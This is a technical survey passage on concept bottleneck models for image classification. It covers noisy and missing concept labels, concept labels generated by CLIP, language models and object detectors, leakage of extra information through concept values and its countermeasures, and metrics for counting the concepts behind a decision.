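In the knee X-ray experiment, missing labels changed the task itself. The Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded joint-space narrowing for every participant, but recorded the other signs only for people who had reached grade 2 on the original scale of 0 to 4 in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues followed earlier researchers in entering zero for everyone else, assuming that people without arthritis lacked the signs. The concepts then could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so they merged the two grades, leaving a four-level scale.

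A safer treatment is to leave a missing entry out of the training loss, as *Measuring What Matters* does in its experiments, so that the model isn't trained on a false label. This helps less when labels are not missing at random. If radiologists tend to omit minor findings from their reports, for example, the remaining labels overrepresent severe cases.

### What wrong labels do to the model

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage from wrong labels by flipping each concept label with a fixed probability before training. They used the bird task with the same image network and linear head as in 2020. The last column gives the accuracy after a person has corrected every concept on the test photographs.

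| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Flipping only 10% of the labels lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points. Rare concepts help explain this large drop. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show a certain attribute. After 10% of the labels flip, 45 of those 50 are still labelled correctly, but 95 of the other 950 are now wrongly labelled as showing the attribute, so about two thirds of the photographs with that label don't show it.

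About 23% of the concepts were especially vulnerable to label errors, losing more accuracy than the average. With 20% of labels flipped, the model got these concepts right 66.5% of the time and the others 99.0% of the time. With 40% flipped, the figures were 39.6%, which is worse than a coin toss, and 98.6%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the head were among the vulnerable ones.

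Errors in the concept labels also damage the head. A model trained with 40% of its concept labels flipped reached 53.1% accuracy even when given all the correct concepts, while the model trained on clean labels reached 74.3% with no corrections. Correcting the concepts doesn't fully make up for the bad labels because the head's weights were fitted to them.

Wrong class labels do much less harm than wrong concept labels. Park and colleagues found that flipping both species and concept labels gave hardly worse results than flipping concept labels alone. They suggest this is because a single linear layer has too little capacity to memorise wrong answers.

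*Measuring What Matters* reports a similar pattern in a test where models judged whether completed Sudoku boards were valid, with one concept for each row, column and block. When 30% of the training answers were wrong, an ordinary network lost about 20 points of accuracy and a concept bottleneck lost about five. When the head used a hand-written rule to combine the concepts instead of a trained one, the wrong answers had no effect.

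Flipping 20% of the concept labels did less harm on the animal pictures than on the birds, lowering accuracy from 86.5% to 82.3%, although flipping 40% lowered it to 41.9%. The flips were also random and independent, and a vote within each species would remove such errors. The experiment is therefore a better guide to collections such as SkinCon, where one person labels each image individually. It is less informative about shared misunderstandings, such as confusing red with rufous, which a vote would not remove.

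Park and colleagues tried two remedies. The first changes training to favor weights that can shift slightly while barely raising the loss. With 20% of labels flipped, it raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%.

The second approach has a person correct the concepts the model is least certain about. Ten such corrections per photograph raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, compared with 62.1% for ten corrections chosen at random. But this moves the labelling from the training set to every new photograph, which is hard to justify when the model will be used on many photographs.

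### Deciding which concepts to label

Someone has to choose the concepts before anyone can label the images. The concepts must be visible in the image, distinct enough for annotators to agree on, and together sufficient to determine the answer. For SkinCon, two dermatologists worked from a standard textbook and had to agree on every term. The bird list drew on the knowledge of whoever built the identification tool.

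Some of the labels turn out to be useless. Koh and colleagues discarded 200 of the 312 bird attributes because too few species had them, which removed about 2.4 million of the 3.7 million entries. They also discarded 8 of the 18 knee signs that radiologists had assessed, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. Keeping these rare signs had made the predicted grades worse.

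In SkinCon, only 22 of the 48 concepts appear in at least 50 photographs of the main collection, and Daneshjou and colleagues used just those 22 in their experiments. A network cannot learn to detect a mark from a handful of examples. But rare marks can be very useful to an expert, since a mark that only one species has identifies that species immediately.

Missing concepts are harder to notice than surplus ones. A model trained on an incomplete list may have excellent concept accuracy and still lack a concept it needs, and a user cannot correct a concept that is not in the model. In the synthetic robot task, a bottleneck with an incomplete list stayed about two points below an ordinary network even after a person corrected every concept. Adding the missing concept later requires labeling every training image for it, or every class if the classes share their lists.

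### Labelling fewer examples by hand

One way to reduce labelling is to label the concepts on only some of the training images. In semi-supervised training, the model first learns from the labelled images, then predicts the concepts on the rest and continues training with its confident predictions treated as labels. This turns early mistakes into targets for later training. Rare concepts are again a weak point. If 600 of 6,000 images have labels, a concept found in 5% of images appears in only about 30 of the labelled ones.

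Another option is to use the model's uncertainty to choose which images a person labels next. Park and colleagues and Shin and colleagues both found that when people correct a finished model's concept predictions, asking about the least certain concepts first works far better than asking at random. This is encouraging, but their experiments did not test the choice of training labels. Park and colleagues mention semi-supervised training and active selection only as future work. Uncertainty-based selection also overrepresents difficult cases, so the builders need a separate random sample to measure concept accuracy.

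#### Fifty examples with a concept and fifty without

Daneshjou and colleagues reused an existing network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. For each of the 22 concepts, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's features to distinguish 50 photographs with the concept from 50 without it. This used at most 2,200 concept labels. They then trained a linear head on the outputs of these 22 classifiers, using 2,787 other photographs that had diagnoses but no concept labels.

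They tested the result on the second collection by measuring the probability that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. The new model scored 0.639 and the original network 0.595, both poor scores given that guessing would give 0.5. The improvement may come from the additional photographs rather than the concepts, since the original network had not been trained on those photographs in the same way.

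A dermatologist could read the head's weights well enough to question them. "Ulcer" counted most strongly towards malignancy, which makes clinical sense. "Scar" counted towards a benign diagnosis, although skin cancers often return near the scar left by an earlier removal.

The figure of 2,200 labels does not include the search for examples. Finding 50 photographs of a sign that occurs in 2% of cases requires looking at about 2,500. Labelling 3,230 photographs did not produce 50 examples for 26 of SkinCon's 48 concepts.

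#### Opening a trained network to corrections

Laguna and colleagues keep the ordinary network and its head, and add only a way to correct it. The network trains on images and answers alone, and only a small validation set, kept apart from the training data, needs concept labels. As a made-up example, if a hospital set aside 2,000 of its 50,000 X-rays for validation, labelling 14 findings on each would take 28,000 entries instead of 700,000 for the full set.

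The method has three steps.

1. A probe q learns from the validation set to predict the concepts from z, the list of numbers at one of the network's intermediate layers.
2. A doctor supplies corrected concept values c′ for a new X-ray. The method searches for an edited list z′ that stays close to z but from which the probe reads the corrected values.
3. The remaining layers of the network compute a new answer from z′.

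In the second step, the method chooses z′ to minimise

λ L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

where L_C is the concept loss, d is the distance between the two lists, and λ sets how closely the probe's reading must match the doctor's values.

Suppose the layer has two numbers, both 0.2, and the probe's estimate for "fluid in the lungs" is their sum, 0.4. The doctor sees fluid and enters 1. The nearest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.5 and 0.5. If the head computes the disease score as three times the first number minus the second, the score rises from 0.4 to 1.0. With a small λ, both numbers would stop short of 0.5.

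Laguna and colleagues also define a measure of how much corrections help, which they call intervenability. It is the average of

L_Y(ŷ, y) − L_Y(ŷ′, y)

where ŷ is the answer before the correction, ŷ′ the answer after it, and L_Y the loss on the answer. The larger the difference, the more the corrections improve the model. Because this quantity responds smoothly to the network's weights, training can increase it directly. Their fine-tuning procedure minimises

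(1 − β) L_Y(ŷ, y) + β L_Y(ŷ′, y)

on the validation set, where β sets the importance of the corrected answers. At β = 1, only the layers after z change, so the backbone and the probe stay as they were.

They report that fine-tuning made corrections considerably more effective, and that on the chest X-rays the fine-tuned networks gained more from corrections than concept bottlenecks did. Their method also worked when a model that matches images to phrases supplied the concept labels, so it does not need a hand-labelled validation set.

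The method gives up the explanation in terms of concepts, because the network computes its answer from unnamed features until a doctor intervenes. The doctor's correction also depends on the probe, since a poor one would apply the correction to the wrong numbers in the network. On the knee X-rays, probes on an ordinary network predicted the concepts clearly less well than a bottleneck trained on those concepts. Laguna and colleagues' method can use nonlinear probes, which may find concepts that a weighted sum misses, but a small validation set limits how well any probe can learn a rare finding.

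## Concept labels produced by CLIP and language models

Training on a small labelled set needs fewer concept labels, but people still have to supply them. Since 2022, several teams have instead taken labels from models that already connect pictures with words. The best known is CLIP, released by Radford and colleagues in 2021. Its image encoder and text encoder were trained on captioned pictures to place a picture and a fitting phrase close together in one vector space. A researcher can therefore score any picture against any phrase, such as "yellow head", by measuring the angle between their vectors.

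The three main systems of this kind start from a trained backbone and fit a sparse linear head on named concepts, but they differ in how they obtain the concept values.

### A direction for each concept

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert a finished network into a bottleneck in three steps.

1. For each concept, they fit a linear classifier to the features of 50 pictures that show it and 50 that don't, as Daneshjou and colleagues later did for skin photographs. They keep the direction c perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.
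2. For a new picture with features f(x), the concept's value is ⟨f(x), c⟩ / ‖c‖², which measures how far the features extend along c. With features (2, 1) and direction (1, 1), the value is (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5.
3. They fit a sparse linear head from the concept values to the classes, using class labels alone.

The example pictures can come from a different collection than the training pictures. For a skin cancer classifier, the researchers took eight concepts from another set of skin photographs, which required 800 labels, compared with 11,200 for the 112 bird concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck on the same frozen bird network needed about 20 times as many concept labels to match the 58.8% accuracy achieved with those 11,200, but it reached 62.9% when every training photograph was labelled.

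Each direction is a linear probe, like those that Koh and colleagues fitted to ordinary networks. But here the head computes the answer from the probe values, so a user can change a value and see how the answer changes.

The method needs no example pictures when the backbone is CLIP's own image encoder, because the text encoder's vector for "stripes" serves as the direction for stripes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 206 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "cats have whiskers". Accuracy was 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100, higher than with the 170 concepts learned from example pictures. The researchers warn that CLIP is less reliable on specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

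The table shows results with concepts learned from pictures. The skin figures use the same ranking measure as the SkinCon test, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Concepts | Original network | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Birds | 112 | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
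| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the concept-only model comparable to the original on every dataset except CIFAR-100. That is generous, since the model loses 11 points on CIFAR-10 and does clearly worse on the second skin dataset.

### What the residual does to the explanation

The last column shows a hybrid version for cases where the concept list is too poor for the task. After fitting the head g on the concept values f_C(x), the researchers freeze it and fit a second linear layer r directly on the backbone's features, to correct the remaining errors:

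score = g(f_C(x)) + r(f(x))

The layer r, called the residual predictor, recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the model is no longer a bottleneck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concepts give "table" a score of 2.0 and "bed" 1.0, and the residual adds −0.5 to "table" and 1.2 to "bed". The totals are 1.5 and 2.2, so the answer is "bed". A user who reads only the concept contributions would expect "table", because the residual that changed the answer relies on unnamed features. Correcting the concepts does not change the residual's contribution.

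On CIFAR-100 the residual raised accuracy by 16 points, so for at least 16 in every 100 test pictures the concepts alone favour a wrong class and the full model gives the right one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mostly changed answers when the concept part had low confidence, and that the changes corrected mistakes. The concept explanation therefore fails mainly on difficult pictures, where a user is most likely to want an explanation.

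The residual can also weaken edits to the model. In ten scenarios, the researchers trained classifiers on pictures where a class always appeared with a misleading object, such as tables with a dog, and tested them on pictures without that object. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0% without the residual but only from 65.7% to 71.3% with it, since information about dogs could still affect the prediction through the unnamed features.

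A user study gave a milder result. Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers removed concepts that looked irrelevant in nine similar scenarios, spending about 34 seconds on each. Their edits added 9.9 points without the residual and 9.4 with it.

### A concept list from GPT-3 and scores from CLIP

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to any backbone and automated the choice of concepts. They prompted GPT-3, a language model, for the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For "goldfish", it listed features including "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail". Concepts from ConceptNet worked nearly as well on most datasets, but gave only 2.2% accuracy on the bird dataset because ConceptNet had no concepts for names such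 as "groove-billed ani".

The raw lists contain duplicates and useless entries, which five filters remove. The table follows one CIFAR-10 list that began with 177 concepts.

| Reason for removal | Cut-off | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too long | Over 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Too close to a class name | Text similarity above 0.85 | "a cat", "vehicle" | 164 |
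| Too close to another concept | Text similarity above 0.9 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| Apparently absent from the pictures | Mean of the five highest CLIP scores below 0.25 | "a mechanic", "legs" | 147 |
| Poorly matched after training | Similarity to CLIP's scores below 0.45 | "a wheel", "a coffee mug" | 142 |

The last two filters measure CLIP's response to a phrase, which may be poor even when the thing is plainly in the images. They removed "legs" and "a wheel", for example, even though the collection is full of horses and cars.

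The filters are meant to improve readability and hardly affected accuracy. Without them, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car".

#### Matching the projection to CLIP

Next, the method needs a layer that turns the backbone's features into concept values. This layer is a matrix W_c with one row per concept, and its output for a picture is W_c f(x). For concept i, let pᵢ be the list of CLIP scores for that phrase on all the training pictures, and qᵢ the list of the layer's outputs on the same pictures. Both lists are first rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written p̄ᵢ and q̄ᵢ. Training then chooses W_c to minimise

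L(W_c) = −Σᵢ (q̄ᵢ³ · p̄ᵢ³) / (‖q̄ᵢ³‖ ‖p̄ᵢ³‖)

where the cube applies to each entry separately. Each term in the sum is a cosine similarity, so it lies between −1 and 1.

Cubing makes the match depend mainly on pictures with extreme scores. A picture three standard deviations above the mean on both lists adds 3³ × 3³ = 729 to the numerator, while a picture one standard deviation above the mean on both adds 1. Without cubing, they would add 9 and 1.

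CLIP's scores replace concept labels. For ImageNet, 4,505 concepts and 1.28 million training images require about 5.8 billion scores, far more than people could supply by hand. But the layer also learns to reproduce CLIP's mistakes.

#### Accuracy and remaining work

The final step fits a sparse head with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, using the solver that Wong and colleagues wrote for sparse heads on unnamed features. The table compares the result with the black-box network and with a sparse head fitted directly to that network's features. Places365 contains scenes such as bakeries and mountains.

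| Collection | Concepts | Black box | Sparse head on features | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Birds | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

Label-free CBM scores about 2 to 5 points below the black box. Naming the concepts adds nothing to this loss on three collections, where Label-free CBM beats the sparse head on features, and adds about 2 points on the other two.

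The bird results are hard to compare with those of Post-hoc CBM because the black-box accuracies differ. Oikarinen and colleagues report 76.7%, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 61.2% for what both describe as the same published network.

Nobody has to label images or write a concept list. Training took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one GPU, and only one of the five cutoffs had to change between datasets. Oikarinen and colleagues still suggest having an expert work on the concept list, and they recommend using existing concept labels for medical datasets that have them.

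*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) nonetheless applied a similar procedure to chest X-rays, using concepts from GPT-4o and scores from a version of CLIP trained on medical images. It split each concept's scores into two clusters to get yes-or-no labels. This split always marks the concept as present in some X-rays, even if no X-ray in the collection shows it.

The named concepts let people correct the model's mistakes. When the ImageNet version mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a type of hat, setting the value of "a hat" to zero gave the right answer. Oikarinen and colleagues also edited the head, for example by making "a green color" count more towards "grasshopper" and less towards "cricket". Five such edits corrected the predictions for 38 validation pictures and made 17 correct ones wrong.

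### Labels from an object detector

CLIP gives one score for the whole picture, so a high score for "red head" does not show that the picture contains a red head. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaced CLIP's scores with the output of Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes.

They first use a language model to generate a list of concepts for each class, as in Label-free CBM. For each training image, they prompt the detector with the list for that image's class and discard boxes below a confidence threshold. A concept with a remaining box gets the label 1, and every other concept gets 0. They remove concepts that never receive a box.

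A linear layer on the backbone then learns to predict these labels. To vary the examples, the researchers sometimes crop a training picture to one box and mark only that box's concept as present. Finally, they fit a sparse head with an average of five non-zero weights per class. The table compares the resulting model with Label-free CBM under the same limit. The black-box figures come from Oikarinen and colleagues and are for the same types of backbone.

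| Collection | Black box | Label-free CBM, five concepts per class | VLG-CBM, five concepts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| Birds | 76.7% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

VLG-CBM's accuracy is less than a point below the black box's on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, and 3 to 4 points below on the other two datasets. Its short explanations also account for its decisions. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in the bird models, 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, compared with 49% for a Label-free CBM trained without the limit of five.

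The bird model has 723 concepts, and the only human work left is choosing settings such as the confidence threshold.

The detector receives only the concept list for the picture's own class, so a visible property missing from that list is labelled 0. For example, if "black wing" were on the list for the red-winged blackbird but not on the one for the yellow-headed blackbird, every photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird would be labelled as lacking black wings, although the wings are black. The concept labels therefore carry information about the species, which may explain some of the model's high accuracy with so few concepts.

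### Concepts for text

Labelling with a language model is expensive when each concept in each text needs a separate judgement. One earlier system, Text Bottleneck Models, fits a linear predictor to concept labels from GPT-4. With 100 concepts and 500,000 texts, it would need 50 million judgements, plus 100 for each new text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) instead presents CB-LLM, which builds a layer of named concepts into the language model to estimate the concepts in a new text. CB-LLM obtains its training labels without querying GPT-4 and can handle collections of more than 500,000 texts.

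### How good the machine labels are

The accuracies above do not show whether the concept labels are right. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (*Machine Learning*, 2026), Debole, Barbiero and colleagues checked machine labels against existing ones on three collections: the birds, photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses", and computer-drawn scenes with 42 concepts such as "red floor". The machine labels used the same concept names as the existing ones, so differences in vocabulary could not affect the result.

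The table gives precision and then recall. Precision falls when a labeller reports concepts that are absent, and recall falls when it misses concepts that are present. LLaVA is a model that answers questions about pictures.

| Labeller | Drawn scenes | Celebrities | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
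| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

A labeller's performance on one dataset is a poor guide to its performance on another. Grounding DINO was excellent on the bird images but weak on the celebrity images. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models did poorly on the drawn scenes because these differ too much from their training images, since colours and simple shapes should not be difficult in themselves. The figures for CLIP overstate its performance, because the researchers used some of the true labels to set the score above which a concept counts as present.

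They then trained bottlenecks on the machine labels. On the birds, Label-free CBM achieved a species F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 of a bottleneck trained on human labels. But on a measure of concept quality, where perfect concept values score 1 and uninformative ones 0.5, the human-labelled model averaged 0.91, VLG-CBM 0.79 and Label-free CBM only 0.25. The last score is odd, since reversing the concept values would raise it to 0.75, so it is better read as a sign of mismatch with the human labels than as a measure of how large the mismatch is. The main finding, that a bottleneck can predict the right species while its concept values disagree with human labels, does not depend on this score.

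Label-free CBM did better with human raters. Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten pictures with the highest values for each of the 4,505 ImageNet concepts and asked whether the name fitted. The workers said it did in about 76% of ratings, compared with 65% for ordinary ResNet-50 features that a program had named afterwards. Four of the researchers repeated the test on a sample without knowing which model was which, and gave both models lower scores. The test only checks whether a name fits the pictures with the highest values, but users need a concept's value to match its name on any picture.

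#### Concepts that no picture can show

A language model that lists the features of fresh bread may well include "warm to the touch", which is true but can't be seen in a photograph. CLIP still returns a score for the phrase on every photograph. If the scores happen to be higher for loaves than for other things, training produces a unit that detects loaves but is labeled "warm to the touch".

Some published concept lists include concepts that aren't visual. Debole and colleagues found "Loud, rasping voice" and "A Mohs hardness of 10", a measure used for minerals, in the bird vocabulary of Label-free CBM after filtering. Srivastava and colleagues expected the detector in VLG-CBM to remove such entries automatically, but Debole and colleagues found "Loud, rasping voice" and "A loud caw" in its list too. Such entries can easily pass the filter because VLG-CBM keeps a concept if the detector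 draws one sufficiently confident box for it in any training picture.

Users can spot the error when an explanation of a photograph cites a bird's voice as evidence, but errors in visible concepts are harder to notice. A machine labeller can also make the same mistake on every picture of a class. Such errors can survive a majority vote, unlike the random flips that Park and colleagues tested.

Some recent work tries to limit the damage from unreliable machine labels. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate how uncertain each language-model label is and account for this in training. Debole and colleagues suggest asking people to label the concepts models label worst, and *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) likewise proposes refining machine-labelled bottlenecks with minimal human annotation.

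## Tests of whether a concept neuron means what its name says

Wrong labels can cause a unit named "red wing" to measure something other than red wings. The name can also mislead when every label is right. Training pushes the unit's value up where the concept is present and down where it is absent, but the exact value can also carry information that is not part of the concept. If that information helps predict the answer, it is called leakage, and the head can use it.

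### How two decimals can identify a species

Suppose two species both have red wings, and a model gives "red wing" the value 0.61 on photographs of species A and 0.59 on photographs of species B. A person who reads any value above 0.5 as "present" reads both correctly and sees no difference between them. The head can still tell them apart. With v as the concept value, it could compute

score for A = 250v − 150

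score for B = −250v + 150

For v = 0.61, the scores are 2.5 and −2.5, and the softmax gives species A a probability of 99.3%. For v = 0.59, the scores swap and species B gets 99.3%. The red wing would appear in the list of contributions as strong evidence for A and against B, even though both species have one.

Joint training can arrive at such a code with almost no increase in concept loss. If both values were 0.60, the head could not distinguish the two species, and its average loss would be 0.69. Moving the values to 0.61 and 0.59 cuts that loss to 0.007 and raises the average concept loss by only 0.00014. The code would therefore lower the total loss even with λ at 1, a hundred times the weight that Koh and colleagues used for the birds.

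Sequential training can leak too, though less easily. The image network never learns from the species names, but if species A has slightly brighter wings, its predicted values may be slightly higher, say 0.61 instead of 0.59, and a head fitted to those values can use the difference to identify the species. Independent training fits the head to true values of 0 and 1, so the head can't learn to use such differences.

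Leakage also undermines corrections. If a birdwatcher correctly enters 1 to confirm the red wing, the scores become 100 and −100 whichever species is in the photograph, so the model classifies every bird of species B as species A.

Leakage helps the model here because the concept list cannot separate the two species. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) states that, in general, a concept bottleneck assumes the picture adds nothing about the answer once the concepts are known, and leakage occurs where this assumption fails. It fails for most real tasks because few concept lists are complete.

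### One concept that predicts almost as well as ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training models on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck at a time. They compared each model with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. A model that passes on only the concept should do about as well as this predictor. The table gives the error in the predicted arthritis grade.

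| Model | Best single concept | Worst single concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model reached an error of 0.44 with a single concept, far below the 0.80 obtained from that concept's true value. An ordinary network with no bottleneck had done no better than 0.44 in the 2020 experiments, so a single number named after one sign of arthritis gave the head about as much information as the whole image did. Margeloiu and colleagues kept the λ of 1 from the original experiments, so this happened even with a substantial weight on the concept loss.

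The sequential model beat the true value for nine of the ten concepts, but only by 0.02 to 0.09. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three procedures that makes concepts work as claimed. Independent training lowers accuracy on the bird data, as the 2020 results showed.

They also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. The same happened with independent training, so leakage from the species names cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that all photographs of a species share one list of concept labels, so a network can get leg colour right by recognising the species from its head. Margeloiu and colleagues add that saliency methods may be poorly suited to bottlenecks, which makes the maps weaker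 evidence than the one-concept test.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) also showed that concept values encode information beyond the concepts, and that the natural countermeasures do not fully prevent this.

### Passing on only yes or no

The simplest countermeasure is to round each predicted probability to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.5, both 0.61 and 0.59 become 1, so the head gets the same input for both species. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) built on this idea in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They observe that a head trained on predicted probabilities gives better answers than one trained on true concepts, but the concepts are less accurate and correcting them helps less. They attribute the gap to an insufficient concept list and an image network that predicts the concepts in too simple a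 way.

The second weakness matters more after rounding. Suppose a blurred photograph shows either a species with black wings and a black back or one with brown wings and a brown back, each with probability 50%. A network that decides each concept separately may settle on black wings and a brown back, which fits neither species. The autoregressive bottleneck of Havasi and colleagues predicts the concepts one after another and takes the earlier ones into account:

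P(c₁, …, c_k | x) = P(c₁ | x) · P(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · P(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

Once it has settled on black wings, it also makes the back black.

Rounding limits each concept to one bit, but that bit can still carry information other than the concept. If a network wrongly reports a red wing for one brown species and not for another, the mistake helps to identify the species. A network with 112 concepts can make many such mistakes, but they lower concept accuracy, so checking predictions against concept labels can reveal them. Rounding also discards uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to keep graded values without leaking extra information by using Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the concept predictor several times with random units switched off.

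### A penalty on everything except the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the fault to the training objective, which requires the number zⱼ to be enough to recover concept cⱼ but allows it to contain other information too. In the worst case, zⱼ could encode the entire picture and still satisfy the concept loss perfectly.

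Their remedy adds a third term to the loss. For yes-or-no concepts, and leaving constants aside, training minimises

L_Y + β Σⱼ L_C(zⱼ, cⱼ) + γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The new term pulls zⱼ towards the same value on every picture that shows the concept, so any variation among those pictures costs something. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each zⱼ. If zⱼ is a logit, the values 0.61 and 0.59 correspond to 0.45 and 0.36, a difference that this noise would drown.

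The targets also simplify corrections. A user who sees the concept sets zⱼ to 3. The head was trained on this value, so the user does not need the percentile rule from 2020.

To test for leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties of the pictures out of the concept list. They trained one classifier to predict an omitted property from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the concept values zⱼ. The hidden information in the table is the share of the uncertainty about an omitted property that the values zⱼ remove beyond what the true concepts reveal. The penalised model uses their highest setting of γ. Shapes3D and MPI3D contain pictures of single objects that vary in a few controlled ways.

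| Collection | Hidden information, standard CBM | Hidden information, penalised | Accuracy, standard CBM | Accuracy, autoregressive | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

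The Shapes3D result is the clearest demonstration of leakage in this literature. The task was to identify an object's shape from four options, and the only concepts were its colour and size, which have nothing to do with shape. A model that used only those concepts could do little better than guess, but the standard bottleneck named every shape correctly. It also predicted every concept with 100% accuracy, so concept accuracy did not reveal the leakage.

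Almudévar and colleagues argue that the penalised model's lower accuracy should not count against it, because it shows how little the listed concepts can predict. That is fair if the purpose is explanation, but a builder who also needs the higher accuracy has to find the missing concepts. The penalty worked much better on the controlled pictures than on photographs, and on CIFAR-10 it removed almost nothing. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is still difficult on varied data and that γ has to be tuned.

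They also measured how correcting concepts affects the answers on CIFAR-10, birds and animals. Correcting several concepts could raise the error of a standard bottleneck. The penalised models with low or medium γ improved most when a person corrected only some of the concepts. On the animals, where little leaked, all the designs behaved almost identically.

### Counting the concepts behind a decision

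These tests need true values for the concepts or for the omitted properties. Bottlenecks with machine-made concepts usually have neither, so researchers limit how many concepts the head may use, which is a cruder safeguard.

The reason for a limit is that a dense head can undo almost any bottleneck. Take a backbone with two features, f₁ and f₂, and two concept units with arbitrary names that compute u₁ = f₁ + f₂ and u₂ = f₁ − f₂. Any class score of the original network can be rewritten in terms of them:

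w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ = ((w₁ + w₂)/2)·u₁ + ((w₁ − w₂)/2)·u₂

The bottleneck then makes exactly the same predictions as the black box, whatever its units are called. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), Srivastava and colleagues demonstrated this with a concept layer of random, untrained weights. A dense head matched the black box's accuracy once there were about as many concepts as features. Sparser heads recovered less of that accuracy. Other studies found that half as many concepts as features can be enough. A head limited to a few units per class cannot reverse the layer's mixing of features.

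Srivastava and colleagues therefore proposed comparing bottlenecks at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class. The previous section's VLG-CBM models with five weights per class have an NEC of 5.

De Santis and colleagues object that NEC restricts the total vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts for the entire task. A class can need many concepts even if each picture needs few. ImageNet's pineapple class includes both peeled pineapples on plates and pineapples growing in fields. De Santis and colleagues propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts concepts per decision. For one picture and one class, the calculation has three steps.

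1. Multiply each concept's logit by its weight for the class and drop the sign. This gives the absolute contribution u_k of concept k.
2. Add up all the contributions.
3. Starting with the largest, count how many contributions it takes to reach a share τ of that total, usually 95%.

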